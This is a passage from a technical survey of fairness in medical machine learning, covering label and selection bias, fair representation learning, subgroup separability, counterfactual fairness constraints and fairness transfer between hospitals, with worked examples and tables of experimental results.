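The smallest possible cost is easy to calculate when the condition is more common in one group. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ that has the condition, and suppose a model classes the same share $q$ of each group as positive. At least $|q - \pi_a|$ of its predictions in group $a$ must be wrong, so the two groups' error rates satisfy

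$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

For Alzheimer's rates of 5% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, that is at least 250 wrong diagnoses, the number calculated earlier for demographic parity. The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. It may also have no practical effect, because a model that has only a weak finding to use makes more errors than this anyway.

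Parikh and colleagues measured how much performance models lost when group information was removed, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate of positives and kept the same rates in training and test data, so the comparison was IID. After training, they fitted new classifiers to see how well these could still predict the group from the representation. The table gives the results for Dutch census records and for oedema (a build-up of fluid) on X-rays.

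| | ERM | Independent of group | Independent given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: AUC for the label | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Census: AUC for the group | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Census: gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Oedema: AUC for the label | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Oedema: AUC for the group | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Oedema: gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Neither version had a higher AUC for the label than ERM in any of the seven tasks, as the proof predicts. The census results also show that full independence can damage other kinds of fairness. On the X-rays, FRL did little harm and made error rates more equal, but it removed only some of the group information. Calibration still suffered, with the difference between the sexes in how far predicted oedema risks missed the actual rate rising from 1 point to 10. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies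 also found benefits from FRL because the methods reduced the group information without removing it, which had a mild regularising effect.

Full independence is also a poor fit for unfair prevalence disparities because it holds only at the disease rates in the training data. If a clinic's records understate one group's rate and the representation has the same distribution in both groups there, the distributions will differ in the target population, where that group has more disease. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal rates, the gap in positive predictions grew from 2 points to 19. Independence given the label does not depend on the rates, and the corresponding gap in error rates stayed between 3 and 5 points. Even with this kind of independence, the predicted risks would need correcting to the target rate.

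### Subgroup separability

How much group information there is to remove depends on the images. Subgroup separability is the ease with which a model can tell a person's group from the input. Its role follows from writing the training distribution as a sum over groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_a P(Y=1 \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x)$$

Take the earlier patient with a true risk of 60%, from a group in which a quarter of the ill have the wrong label. The model learns an average of 45%, the rate of positive labels for such patients in that group, and 60%, the rate in the other group. The weights depend on the image:

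| Probability that the patient belongs to the mislabelled group, judging by the image | Risk learned by ERM |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 58.5% |

At a 50% threshold, the patient gets the wrong result only if the image makes membership of the mislabelled group more than two-thirds likely.

With low separability, however, the error remains and is spread over everyone. If the groups are equal in size and the model cannot distinguish them, a patient whose true risk is 55% gets a prediction of 48% whichever group they belong to. The model then misses patients at the same true risk in both groups, so a metric that compares groups doesn't detect the error. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) derive this result in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* and warn that fairness metrics may be inappropriate for such data.

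### The 2023 experiment

The mislabelling experiment described at the start comes from this paper. The researchers used five public datasets, each with one or more sensitive attributes, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. They measured separability by training networks to predict the group. To create the biased labels, they relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group, called Group 1. For each pair they trained ten disease classifiers on the biased labels and ten on the original ones, with different random seeds.

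The last column below shows the share of all Group 1 labels, including those for healthy people, that the relabelling made wrong. It is calculated from the disease rates in the paper's supplement.

| Images and attribute | Group 1 | Separability (AUC) | Wrong labels in Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina), sex | Women | 0.642 | 5% |
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | Women | 0.723 | 3% |
| HAM10000, age | 60 and over | 0.803 | 7% |
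| PAPILA, age | 60 and over | 0.812 | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | Darker | 0.891 | 3% |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray), age | 60 and over | 0.920 | 24% |
| MIMIC (chest X-ray), age | 60 and over | 0.930 | 19% |
| CheXpert, race | Non-white | 0.936 | 23% |
| MIMIC, race | Non-white | 0.951 | 16% |
| CheXpert, sex | Women | 0.980 | 23% |
| MIMIC, sex | Women | 0.986 | 17% |

For the five pairs with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. At higher separability, accuracy fell more for Group 1 and the other group was mostly unharmed, although accuracy also fell significantly for men in MIMIC. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, so each sex in effect had a smaller dataset.

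These results fit the theory, but disease rates and dataset sizes also change down the table. All the pairs with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and most people in those datasets are ill, so relabelling a quarter of the ill made far more labels wrong. In the women's skin images it made only 3% wrong, so an otherwise perfect model that reproduced every mistake would lose just 3 points of accuracy. The datasets with low separability are also smaller, which makes a loss harder to detect. PAPILA has 420 images, about 84 of them in the test set. A supplementary experiment varied the share of mislabelled patients, and the order of the datasets stayed mostly the same, but this does not separate the effect of separability from that of disease rates.

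In the 2023 study, the researchers also measured how much group information each trained network had learned, by freezing the network and retraining only its last layer to predict the group. Among models trained on the wrong labels, those whose images revealed more about the group also tended to encode more group information. This association was significant, but it was not significant among models trained on the original labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that outline skin lesions, where the learned features separated the groups more as the injected label bias increased. Neither result proves that a network uses the group information in its predictions, since features of the disease can also reveal the group.

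### A cleaner comparison on mammograms

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, used one set of mammograms throughout to avoid differences between datasets. The task was to tell dense from less dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as less dense.

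Some groups were defined by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), and others were random thirds of the images, which no network could tell apart (an AUC of 0.50). The figures below are the share of dense cases in the mislabelled group that the model found, judged by the original labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Threshold set on original labels | Threshold set on biased labels |
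|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

The first two results support the theory well. Mislabelling a group that the model could not recognise did almost no harm if the threshold was set using correct labels, but a small group that it could recognise lost 17 points when mislabelled.

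The Hologic result shows that group size and the choice of threshold matter too. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the less dense cases in a validation set counted as dense. Mislabelling lowered the scores of dense Hologic images, but Hologic images made up most of the data, so a threshold set on correct labels fell as well. When the validation labels were biased, mislabelled dense images counted as false alarms. Keeping false alarms at 10% then required a higher threshold, and the model missed almost half of the dense cases in that group. A hospital may therefore be able to undo some of the damage with a small validation set that has reliable labels. A single threshold for everybody would not be enough for a small group that the model recognises.

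Groups that are easy to tell apart in the images may not be far apart in a particular model's representation. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied each group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, although age is easy to read from X-rays. A skin-lesion model did almost 10% worse on images from one source when it had not been fine-tuned on any of them. The distance between the groups in the model's representation predicted how much their shares mattered. Alloula and colleagues also prove that if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and people with the same label have similar representations in both groups, then changing the mix of groups has little effect on one group's accuracy relative to the other's.

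### The 660 training runs

For their test of FRL, Jones and colleagues used the same eleven pairs and made three biased versions of each dataset, one for each disparity. They changed a random half of the ill people in Group 1:

- **Prevalence:** they dropped these people from the dataset.
- **Presentation:** they blurred these people's images.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled these people as healthy.

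The paper's appendix also lists the relabelling under "prevalence disparities", evidently by mistake. Including the original data, there were four versions of each dataset. With three methods (ERM, adversarial FRL and class-conditional FRL) and five random seeds, this gives 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs. The shorter account by Jones and Glocker mentions three seeds, but a total of 660 requires five.

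On IID data, FRL was about as accurate as ERM or less accurate for every pair and both groups. The proof does not explain the size of the losses, which were largest where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when group information is hard to extract, it is more tightly entangled with the signs of disease, so removing it also damages those signs.

In the other runs, models trained on biased data were tested on the original data. FRL helped only under presentation disparities with high separability, where it made predictions for Group 1 more accurate. Under the other two disparities it gave little benefit, and at low separability it made predictions much worse for both groups. Across all three disparities, FRL's accuracy relative to ERM's rose with separability. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, was 0.56 for Group 1 and 0.60 for the other group, both significant.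 Class-conditional FRL showed the same trends.

A simple calculation may explain why hiding the group does so little to correct for wrong labels. If half of Group 1's ill members are wrongly labelled healthy, a model that recognises the group predicts a risk of 30% for a patient whose true risk is 60%. If the groups are equally large, a model that cannot recognise the group predicts 45% for such patients in both groups. The prediction for Group 1 is now closer to the true risk but still below a 50% threshold, and the prediction for similar patients in the other group has fallen below it too.

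FRL's success with blurred images may be partly due to how the researchers made them. They blurred only the images of ill people in Group 1, so blur was a sign of group membership and a perfect sign of disease. ERM could learn to rely on blur, which was useless on the test images because they were all sharp. A method that removes signs of the group should also remove this shortcut. The ultrasound example has no such shortcut, because the lesions themselves look different, so the improvement on blurred images is weak evidence that FRL would help there. The improvement does suggest that a presentation disparity alone cannot explain FRL's failure on the colour and grey photographs described earlier.

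### What injected bias can show

Injecting bias lets researchers isolate its effect. They choose at random whom to mislabel, drop or blur, and change nothing else, so a consistent difference between models trained on the two versions of the data must come from that change. They also have a test set for the target population. Real datasets rarely come with one, and Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had unbiased data could train on it instead.

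The main weakness is that the original data only stand in for an unbiased population. The 2023 paper acknowledges that some of the datasets may already underdiagnose certain groups, and states that using them is not an endorsement of their quality. It describes this bias as probably smaller than the injected bias and unlikely to affect the results much. But the two radiologists who reviewed samples from the same chest X-ray collections each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

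Suppose the original labels already miss 20% of the ill people in Group 1. For a patient with a true risk of 60%, a model trained on these "clean" labels predicts 48%, and one trained after a further quarter of the recorded cases are relabelled as healthy predicts 36%. The experiment measures a loss of 12 points, although the second model is 24 points from the truth. A method that corrected both errors would score worse on the test set than one that corrected only the injected error.

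The published disease rates show another problem with the assumption. Several of the original datasets have large prevalence disparities of their own, and dropping half of the ill people from Group 1 does not always increase them:

| Data | Group 0 | Group 1, original | Group 1, after dropping half the ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, age | 58% | 75% | 60% |
| HAM10000, age | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| MIMIC, sex | 71% | 67% | 50% |

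In all four pairs where the attribute is age, the procedure brought the two groups' disease rates closer together, so the link between group and disease was weaker in the "biased" training data than in the "unbiased" test data. The runs still test a prevalence shift, because disease rates changed between training and testing, but the age runs don't test whether FRL can remove a spurious link between group and disease. If older people really are ill more often, the link also holds in the target population, where forcing independence should do harm.

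Injected mistakes are also simpler than real ones. Mislabelling a random quarter of ill patients gives them all the same recording rate, while doctors probably miss mild disease more often than advanced disease. Stanley and colleagues came closer to real mistakes by mislabelling only the less extreme of the dense cases, but they also had to assume that the original labels were correct. Such experiments can show what a known bias does to a model, but not whether a hospital's records contain that bias or how much of it.

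### Generating whole datasets from causal models

Researchers can generate new datasets from a causal model of a real dataset instead of altering the real one. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* to test whether common advice about fairness still holds when the data change slightly. They used six tabular datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and heart disease.

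Their tool first infers causal diagrams from the data. As with exercise and weight, the direction of an arrow often cannot be determined from the data alone, so the tool produces a set of equivalent diagrams. In US census data, for example, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way. The tool fits many structural causal models to each diagram, generates a dataset from each model and rejects records that are too unlike the real ones. It then searches for two similar datasets on which the same practice has different effects.

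One of the practices was to leave the sensitive attribute out of the inputs, which is the simplest relative of FRL. Monjezi and colleagues measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model finds. For the census data, they report that dropping gender reduced this gap by 13 points under one diagram and increased it by 9 under an equivalent one. Their results table has different figures for the same data, but it also shows a reversal. With decision trees, the gap rose by 6 points in one dataset and fell by 6 in the other. Two methods that adjust a model's decisions after training were also unreliable. One gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, and the other in 2.

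The generated datasets must have differed in more than the direction of the arrow, such as in the strength of the fitted relationships, because equivalent diagrams can produce exactly the same data, and a model trained by ERM on the same data learns the same thing. In some of the other tests, the practice had different effects in two datasets that came from the same diagram with different weights.

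The study is better evidence that the effects of fairness practices are sensitive to modest changes in the data. That evidence comes from a search for the worst pairs, so it doesn't show how often a practice would fail. The causal models behind the generated data are linear and assume no hidden common causes, and the tool rejected roughly half of the census records they produced. Monjezi and colleagues did not try to explain which features of a diagram make a practice fail. They also measured the gap between groups within each generated dataset, not accuracy in a separate target population, so a practice that passed their test could still be the wrong one for P*.

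## Records missing by selection: when a fairness constraint finds the target's best predictor

FRL restricts the information about a person's group that a network may encode. A hospital can also restrict the predictions themselves, by accepting only models that meet some fairness condition. The best model that meets the condition can't outperform the best model overall on the training distribution, because it comes from a smaller set, but it can do so in a target population with a different distribution.

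### A constraint that loses on the records and wins in the target

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, half of whom are ill. In each group, 500 people have a certain finding, and 400 of them are ill, compared with 100 of the 500 without it. The records include everyone in the first group and all the healthy people in the second, but only a fifth of the second group's ill people with the finding and a fifth of those without it.

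| In the records | Ill | Healthy | Risk learned by ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, with the finding | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| First group, without it | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Second group, with the finding | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Second group, without it | 20 | 400 | 5% |

At a threshold of 50%, ERM classifies everyone in the second group as healthy. An equal opportunity constraint requires the model to find the same share of the recorded ill people in each group. The most accurate model that meets this constraint classifies everyone with the finding as ill, which finds 80% of the ill in each group.

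| Accuracy | ERM | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| On the records | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| In the target, if 400 ill people are missing | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| In the target, if nobody is missing | 81.3% | 80.0% |

The last row differs only in assuming that the second group really has 600 people, 100 of them ill. The target population then matches the records, and the constraint lowers performance by 1.3 points in both.

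### Counterfactual fairness and the selection theorem

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give conditions under which a constrained model is the best possible one for the target population. Their constraint is counterfactual fairness, which Chiappa and Gillam had relaxed to cover unfair pathways only. If $X(a)$ is the input a person would have had as a member of group $a$, it requires of a model $f$ that, for everyone and for any two groups,

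$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$$

It isn't always clear what $X(a')$ means. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask, without answering, what the world would look like if Bob were white. He might have had white parents, or his parents might have had white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

Let $X^{\perp}$ be the part of the input that group membership does not affect, such as the finding in the example. A counterfactually fair model can depend only on $X^{\perp}$. The theorem also assumes that the link between group and label is "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other and that, once $X^{\perp}$ and $A$ are known, the rest of the input adds no information about $Y$.

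Take the counterfactually fair model with the lowest risk in P, under squared error or cross-entropy. The theorem states that no model of any kind has a lower risk in a target population without selection, if either of these conditions holds:

- **Selection on the label.** Group and label both affect who enters the dataset ($A \rightarrow I \leftarrow Y$), and the label is equally common in P and P*.
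- **Selection on predictors.** Group and $X^{\perp}$ affect who enters the dataset ($A \rightarrow I \leftarrow X^{\perp}$), and $X^{\perp}$ affects the label.

Without selection, a person's group provides no further information about the label once $X^{\perp}$ is known, so the best predictor in the target is $P^*(Y \mid X^{\perp})$. The best counterfactually fair predictor in P is $P(Y \mid X^{\perp})$. The proof then has to show that these two conditional probabilities are equal.

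Under selection on the label, people with the same label have the same distribution of $X^{\perp}$ whether or not they are in the dataset. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P^*(y \mid x^{\perp}) = \frac{P(x^{\perp} \mid y)\, P^*(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x^{\perp} \mid y')\, P^*(y')}$$

which equals $P(y \mid x^{\perp})$ if $P^*(y) = P(y)$. The numerical example fails this last condition, since 37.5% of the people in the records are ill, compared with 50% in the target. A model that uses only the finding would learn risks of 71% and 13% from the records, when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. Its decisions are right at a threshold of 50% but would be wrong at 75%. If the records also left out four-fifths of the first group's healthy people, half of those remaining would be ill, and the model would learn exactly 80% and 20%.

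The constraint makes the same adjustment as the prior-odds correction in the skin-cancer example, using the rate in the pooled records as the target rate for both groups. It needs no outside estimate of the rate, but its accuracy depends on how close the pooled rate is to the true rate in the target population.

When selection depends on the predictors, $X^{\perp}$ blocks the path from $I$ to $Y$, so $P(Y \mid X^{\perp})$ is the same in the training data and the target population. But $X^{\perp}$ also blocks the path from $A$ to $Y$, so with enough data, ERM learns the same predictor without any constraint. The constrained model has an advantage only when selection depends on the label.

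Measurement error has no equally simple condition, because the model is trained on recorded labels but has to predict the true ones. In the earlier example with recording rates of 0.75 and 1, the best counterfactually fair predictor assigns a risk of 52.5% to a patient in either group whose true risk is 60%. The constraint makes the error equal in both groups but doesn't remove it, and the size of the remaining error depends on how the recorded labels arose from the true ones.

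### The experiment on census data

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult dataset of US census records on income. They gave everyone a simulated attribute $A$, with equal numbers in each group, and changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8 for people with $A=1$. The attribute therefore affected an input but not income. They used these data as the target population, then made three biased versions by applying measurement error (with probability 0.8), selection on the label (0.5) or selection on predictors (0.8) to people with $A=1$.

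They trained one model on $X$ and $A$, and another on $X$ alone. The counterfactually fair model averages the first model's predictions over the groups, whatever the person's actual group:

$$f_{CF}(x) = P^*(A=1)\, f(x,1) + P^*(A=0)\, f(x,0)$$

| Bias | Accuracy on biased data: ERM / fair | Accuracy in target: ERM / without $A$ / fair | Model trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% / 77.0% | 80.3% / 81.1% / 82.0% | 86.7% |
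| Selection on the label | 87.7% / 86.1% | 85.7% / 86.5% / 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% / 86.6% | 87.0% / 87.0% / 87.0% | 86.8% |

The pattern fits the theory. Under selection on the label, the fair model loses 1.6 points on the biased data, gains 1 point in the target and matches a model trained on the target. Most of that gain comes from leaving out $A$. Under selection on predictors, the constraint makes no difference. Under measurement error, the constraint helps, but the model remains almost 5 points below what the correct labels would have allowed.

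The gains are small, and the paper reports no margins of error. The averaging formula also differs from the model in the theorem. It weights the groups by fixed shares, whereas the best counterfactually fair predictor under selection on the label weights them by how common they are among recorded people with the same $X^{\perp}$. In the numerical example, fixed equal weights would give people with the finding a risk of 62%, compared with 71% from the best counterfactually fair predictor and a correct risk of 80%.

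Nobody can observe what Bob's record would have been, so Anthis and Veitch work out which ordinary metric can stand in for counterfactual fairness. The matching metric is demographic parity under measurement error, equalised odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates) under selection on the label, and calibration under selection on predictors. In the experiment, the fair model met the matching metric to within half a percentage point each time and usually failed the other two badly. The equivalence assumes that no two influences of $A$ cancel out. A hospital also has to know which diagram applies to its data before it can choose the metric.

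### Equal risk when one group is under-sampled

A group may also be under-sampled without regard to its members' labels. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study risk parity, which requires the same average loss in every group. They assume that P and P* differ only in the proportions of the groups, so a model's risk within each group is the same in both populations.

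Let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be ERM's risks in the majority and the minority, and let $F$ be the risk that the best equal-risk model has in both. If ERM does worse for the minority, the constraint lowers the overall risk in the target exactly when the majority's share there is below

$$\frac{R_0 - F}{R_0 - R_1}$$

If ERM has a risk of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, and the equal-risk model has a risk of 18% on both, the constraint lowers the target's error rate only when the majority makes up less than 60% of the target. In a target that is half majority and half minority, the constraint reduces the error rate from 20% to 18%. If the majority makes up 80% of the target, the constraint raises the error rate from 14% to 18%. The constraint therefore does harm when the minority is only slightly under-sampled.

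If the best model for the target already has equal risks, training with risk parity finds that model, however badly the data under-represent the minority. Maity and colleagues prove a similar result for risks compared among people with the same label, provided the overall frequency of each label is the same in P and P*. Anthis and Veitch needed the same condition for selection on the label. Without this condition, the constraint can still do harm even if the target's best model is perfectly fair, because training on the biased data may select a different fair model.

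In a simulation where the minority made up a fifth of the training data and half of the target, a model with an equalised-odds constraint was 3% more accurate in the target and 1% less accurate on the biased data. On the Florida reoffending records, averaged over 100 random splits, the results were:

| | Test data like the training data | Equal numbers from four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loose constraint | 66.8% | 63.4% |
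| Tight constraint | 66.0% | 65.2% |

The four groups combine sex and race (white or non-white). The second column corrects only for the mix of people, not for the effect of unequal policing on the records.

### Recovering the best decisions from missing or mislabelled people

The opening example follows a model by Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. The best classifier marks the same share of each group as positive, and its prediction is wrong with probability $e$, independently of everything else. The second group makes up a share $w$ of the population. Its true positives enter the dataset with probability $\beta_1$ and its true negatives with probability $\beta_0$, and a share $\nu$ of the recorded positives then get a negative label. They prove that training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

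$$(1-w)(1-2e) + w\,[(1-e)\beta_1(1-2\nu) - e\beta_0] > 0$$

$$(1-w)(1-2e) + w\,[(1-e)\beta_0 - e\beta_1(1-2\nu)] > 0$$

These conditions require that, when the two groups are pooled, most people whom the best classifier marks as positive still have a positive label, and most of the others have a negative one. In the example, 480 of the 680 recorded people with the finding are ill, and 800 of the 920 without it are healthy, so both conditions hold. If the second group is at most a quarter of the population and $e$ is below a third, they hold however severe the bias is.

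The proof first shows that losing or mislabelling positives at random doesn't change the share of recorded positives that the best classifier finds, so that classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. It then shows that a model classing the whole second group as negative would have to do the same to the first group to satisfy equal opportunity, and would make many more mistakes there.

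Other constraints fail one of these steps. When labels are wrong, equalised odds rules out the best classifier, because ill people with a negative label count as false alarms in one group only. When people are missing, demographic parity also rules it out. In the example, the best classifier marks 50% of the first group as ill but only 30% of the recorded members of the second. Blum and Stangl's objection to demographic parity doesn't hold when labels are wrong, because relabelling people does not change how many of them the classifier marks as ill. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which demographic parity works.

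Reweighting the second group's positives until they are as common as in the first corrects either bias alone, but not both together. Suppose 25% of the first group is ill, and the second group has 200 ill and 600 healthy people. Half of the second group's ill people are labelled healthy, and two-thirds of its healthy people are missing from the records. The records then show 100 ill people out of 400, which is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing.

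All of this assumes equal disease rates in the two groups. If the second group has less disease, equal opportunity can keep the model from making its best decisions, as in the last row of the opening example. The noise is also unrealistic, because everyone's risk is either $e$ or $1-e$ and nobody is close to the threshold. Sharma and Deshpande allow the noise to vary from person to person, and show that for the original model the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. For arbitrary data, they prove recovery under simple conditions on the bias if the target's best classifier is fair and robust.

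Their method rests on a formula that covers several kinds of bias at once. If $\eta$ is the true risk for an input, then the risk in the biased data is

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\eta}{(1-c)\,\eta + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

With $\nu = 0$ this is the odds correction from the skin-cancer example, and with $c = 1$ it is multiplication by the recording rate. In both cases patients keep their ranking within the group, so a separate threshold for each group can restore the right decisions. We can find those thresholds by imposing equal opportunity, without knowing $\nu$ or $c$. If doctors miss mild disease more often than advanced disease, the ranking changes and the argument no longer applies.

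### What becomes of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated reoffending data with both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. Fairer classifiers were more accurate when judged by the unbiased labels, but less accurate when judged by the biased ones. Researchers often describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan objected that researchers usually assume the labels are biased when they design a model, then ignore that bias when they test it.

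The simulation made the unbiased label independent of group membership. Wick and colleagues call this assumption reasonable in many situations, but say that their conclusions don't apply where it fails. Even where it holds, a fairness constraint alone doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair.

They also proposed a training method that penalises unequal average predictions between groups, computed on a large set of unlabelled people. It worked despite selection bias in the training set. This is consistent with the failure of demographic parity described above, because the method imposes parity on the unlabelled people rather than on the training records. In the opening example, the best classifier marks 50% of one group and 30% of the other in the records, but 50% of both in the full population, so a penalty computed on unlabelled data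 from that population would favour the right model.

*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and argues that selection bias and label bias should give different results. Reweighting dealt with selection bias there but not with label bias. Blum and Stangl were more optimistic about using reweighting to deal with label bias, perhaps because nobody in their model has a risk near the threshold.

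*ABCFair* (2024) avoids simulated labels by using a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels, but their accuracy rose with fairness when tested on unbiased ones. The methods that did best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a hospital that chose among them with an ordinary test set could pick the wrong one.

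In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) trace the trade-off to how well the inputs separate positive from negative cases in each group. Suppose the test scores of ill and healthy people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 3 points apart in one group and 2 points apart in the other. With equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the most accurate threshold misses 6.7% of the ill in the first group and 15.9% in the second. Equalising these rates requires moving at least one group's threshold away from its most accurate value.

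They prove that for a fair classifier that is less than optimal on the given data, there is always some ideal distribution on which it is both fair and optimal. This removes any logical conflict between the two goals, but it gives a hospital little guidance. Even if nobody is missing from the records in the opening example, one can imagine a population in which the constrained model would be best, and the theorem doesn't show that this population is the right target. They also suggest, more practically, collecting further inputs that better separate the ill from the healthy in the disadvantaged group, which can reduce the trade-off on the actual data too.

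*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) explains the trade-off causally and, before training, transforms the data to approximate an imagined fair world.

### Constraints on single pathways

When only some pathways are unfair, a constraint on the whole prediction is too blunt. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* looks for the predictor $\psi$ with the lowest risk among those for which the unfair effect, $\Theta(\psi)$, is zero. For squared error, the solution adjusts the unconstrained predictor $\psi_0$:

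$$\psi^*(x,a) = \psi_0(x,a) - \Theta(\psi_0)\,\frac{D(x,a)}{\mathbb{E}[D^2]}$$

$D$ is the gradient of the constraint. It is large for kinds of people who count heavily in the unfair effect but are rare in the data, so the method changes their predictions most. The constraint raises the squared error on the training distribution P by $\Theta(\psi_0)^2/\mathbb{E}[D^2]$.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, warn that suppressing an unfair path can shift its effect onto a path people have judged fair. In their example, reviewers score job applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. Both degrees deserve a score of 5, but the reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians, so a model given only the degree learns to predict 5.6 for mathematicians and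 4.4 for statisticians. The path from gender through degree looks harmless and had no effect on the reviewers' scores, but it makes the model's predictions for women 0.72 points lower on average than those for men.

A check on the overall gap would miss this, because the gap between men and women has fallen from 2 points to 0.72.

The formula for $\psi^*$ produces the same side effect. Suppose half the applicants are women and the direct effect of gender is constrained to zero, with men as the baseline group. The constraint then compares men with women who have the men's mix of degrees. Raising the scores of the few women with mathematics degrees satisfies it with the least increase in loss.

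| Model | Men, maths / statistics | Women, maths / statistics | Mean squared error against the deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with gender | 6 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 1.00 |
| ERM without gender | 5.6 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 0.36 |
| Direct effect set to zero | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.1 | 0.53 |
| ERM with gender, averaged over gender | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 |

The constrained model has no direct effect of gender, as its designers intended, but a woman now loses 1.8 points for choosing statistics. Most women chose it, so women still score about a point less than men on average, and that gap is now entirely due to their choice of degree. Constraining the path is better than ERM with gender but worse than leaving gender out.

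The last row applies Anthis and Veitch's averaging formula, which works here because the model first learns the effects of gender and the degree separately. The formula gets the level right only because the bonus for men equals the penalty for women. If reviewers had treated men correctly and taken 2 points from women, the average would be 4 for everybody.

Ashurst and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen with fair labels. Suppose the extra points are for coding experience, which the job requires and which more of the men have. If coding experience isn't one of the model's inputs, the model will again mark down statisticians, including those who can code. The remedy here is to record coding experience and use it as an input.

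## Models moved between hospitals: skin disease, health records and kidney injury

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the difference between P and P* themselves, by relabelling, dropping or blurring records. Real hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, and nobody knows all the differences in advance. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested two medical models on new populations. They measured how the gaps between patient groups changed and tried to work out which mechanisms were responsible.

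### Two models in new populations

The first model identifies a skin condition from up to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. The researchers trained it on 12,024 adult cases from an American teledermatology service with 17 sites. They tested it on other cases from the same service, on 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia, and on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the recorded condition was among the model's top three guesses.

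| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

On the American test set, the largest gap between age groups was 1 point, so a developer could reasonably have called the model fair with respect to age. The gap was 13 points in Colombia and 21 in the skin cancer clinics.

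Other gaps hardly changed. The difference between men and women stayed below 3 points everywhere. The largest difference between skin types was 5.5 points in Colombia, compared with 6 in the United States, although few patients in either dataset had the darkest skin types. The model had trained only on adults, but it did better on the 544 children in the Colombian data (85.3%) than on any adult group there.

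The second model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's health record to predict whether they will stay in intensive care for more than three days. All the data came from one Boston hospital. The researchers trained the model on patients from the general medical, surgical and trauma units (17,641 people) and tested it on patients from two cardiac units (10,442 people). Overall accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.7%, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

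The largest gap between any two age groups stayed at about 7 points, but the pattern across age groups changed. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was about average in the general units and 3.5 points above average in the cardiac units. Overall accuracy and the size of the largest gap don't show this change.

### Testing which mechanisms changed

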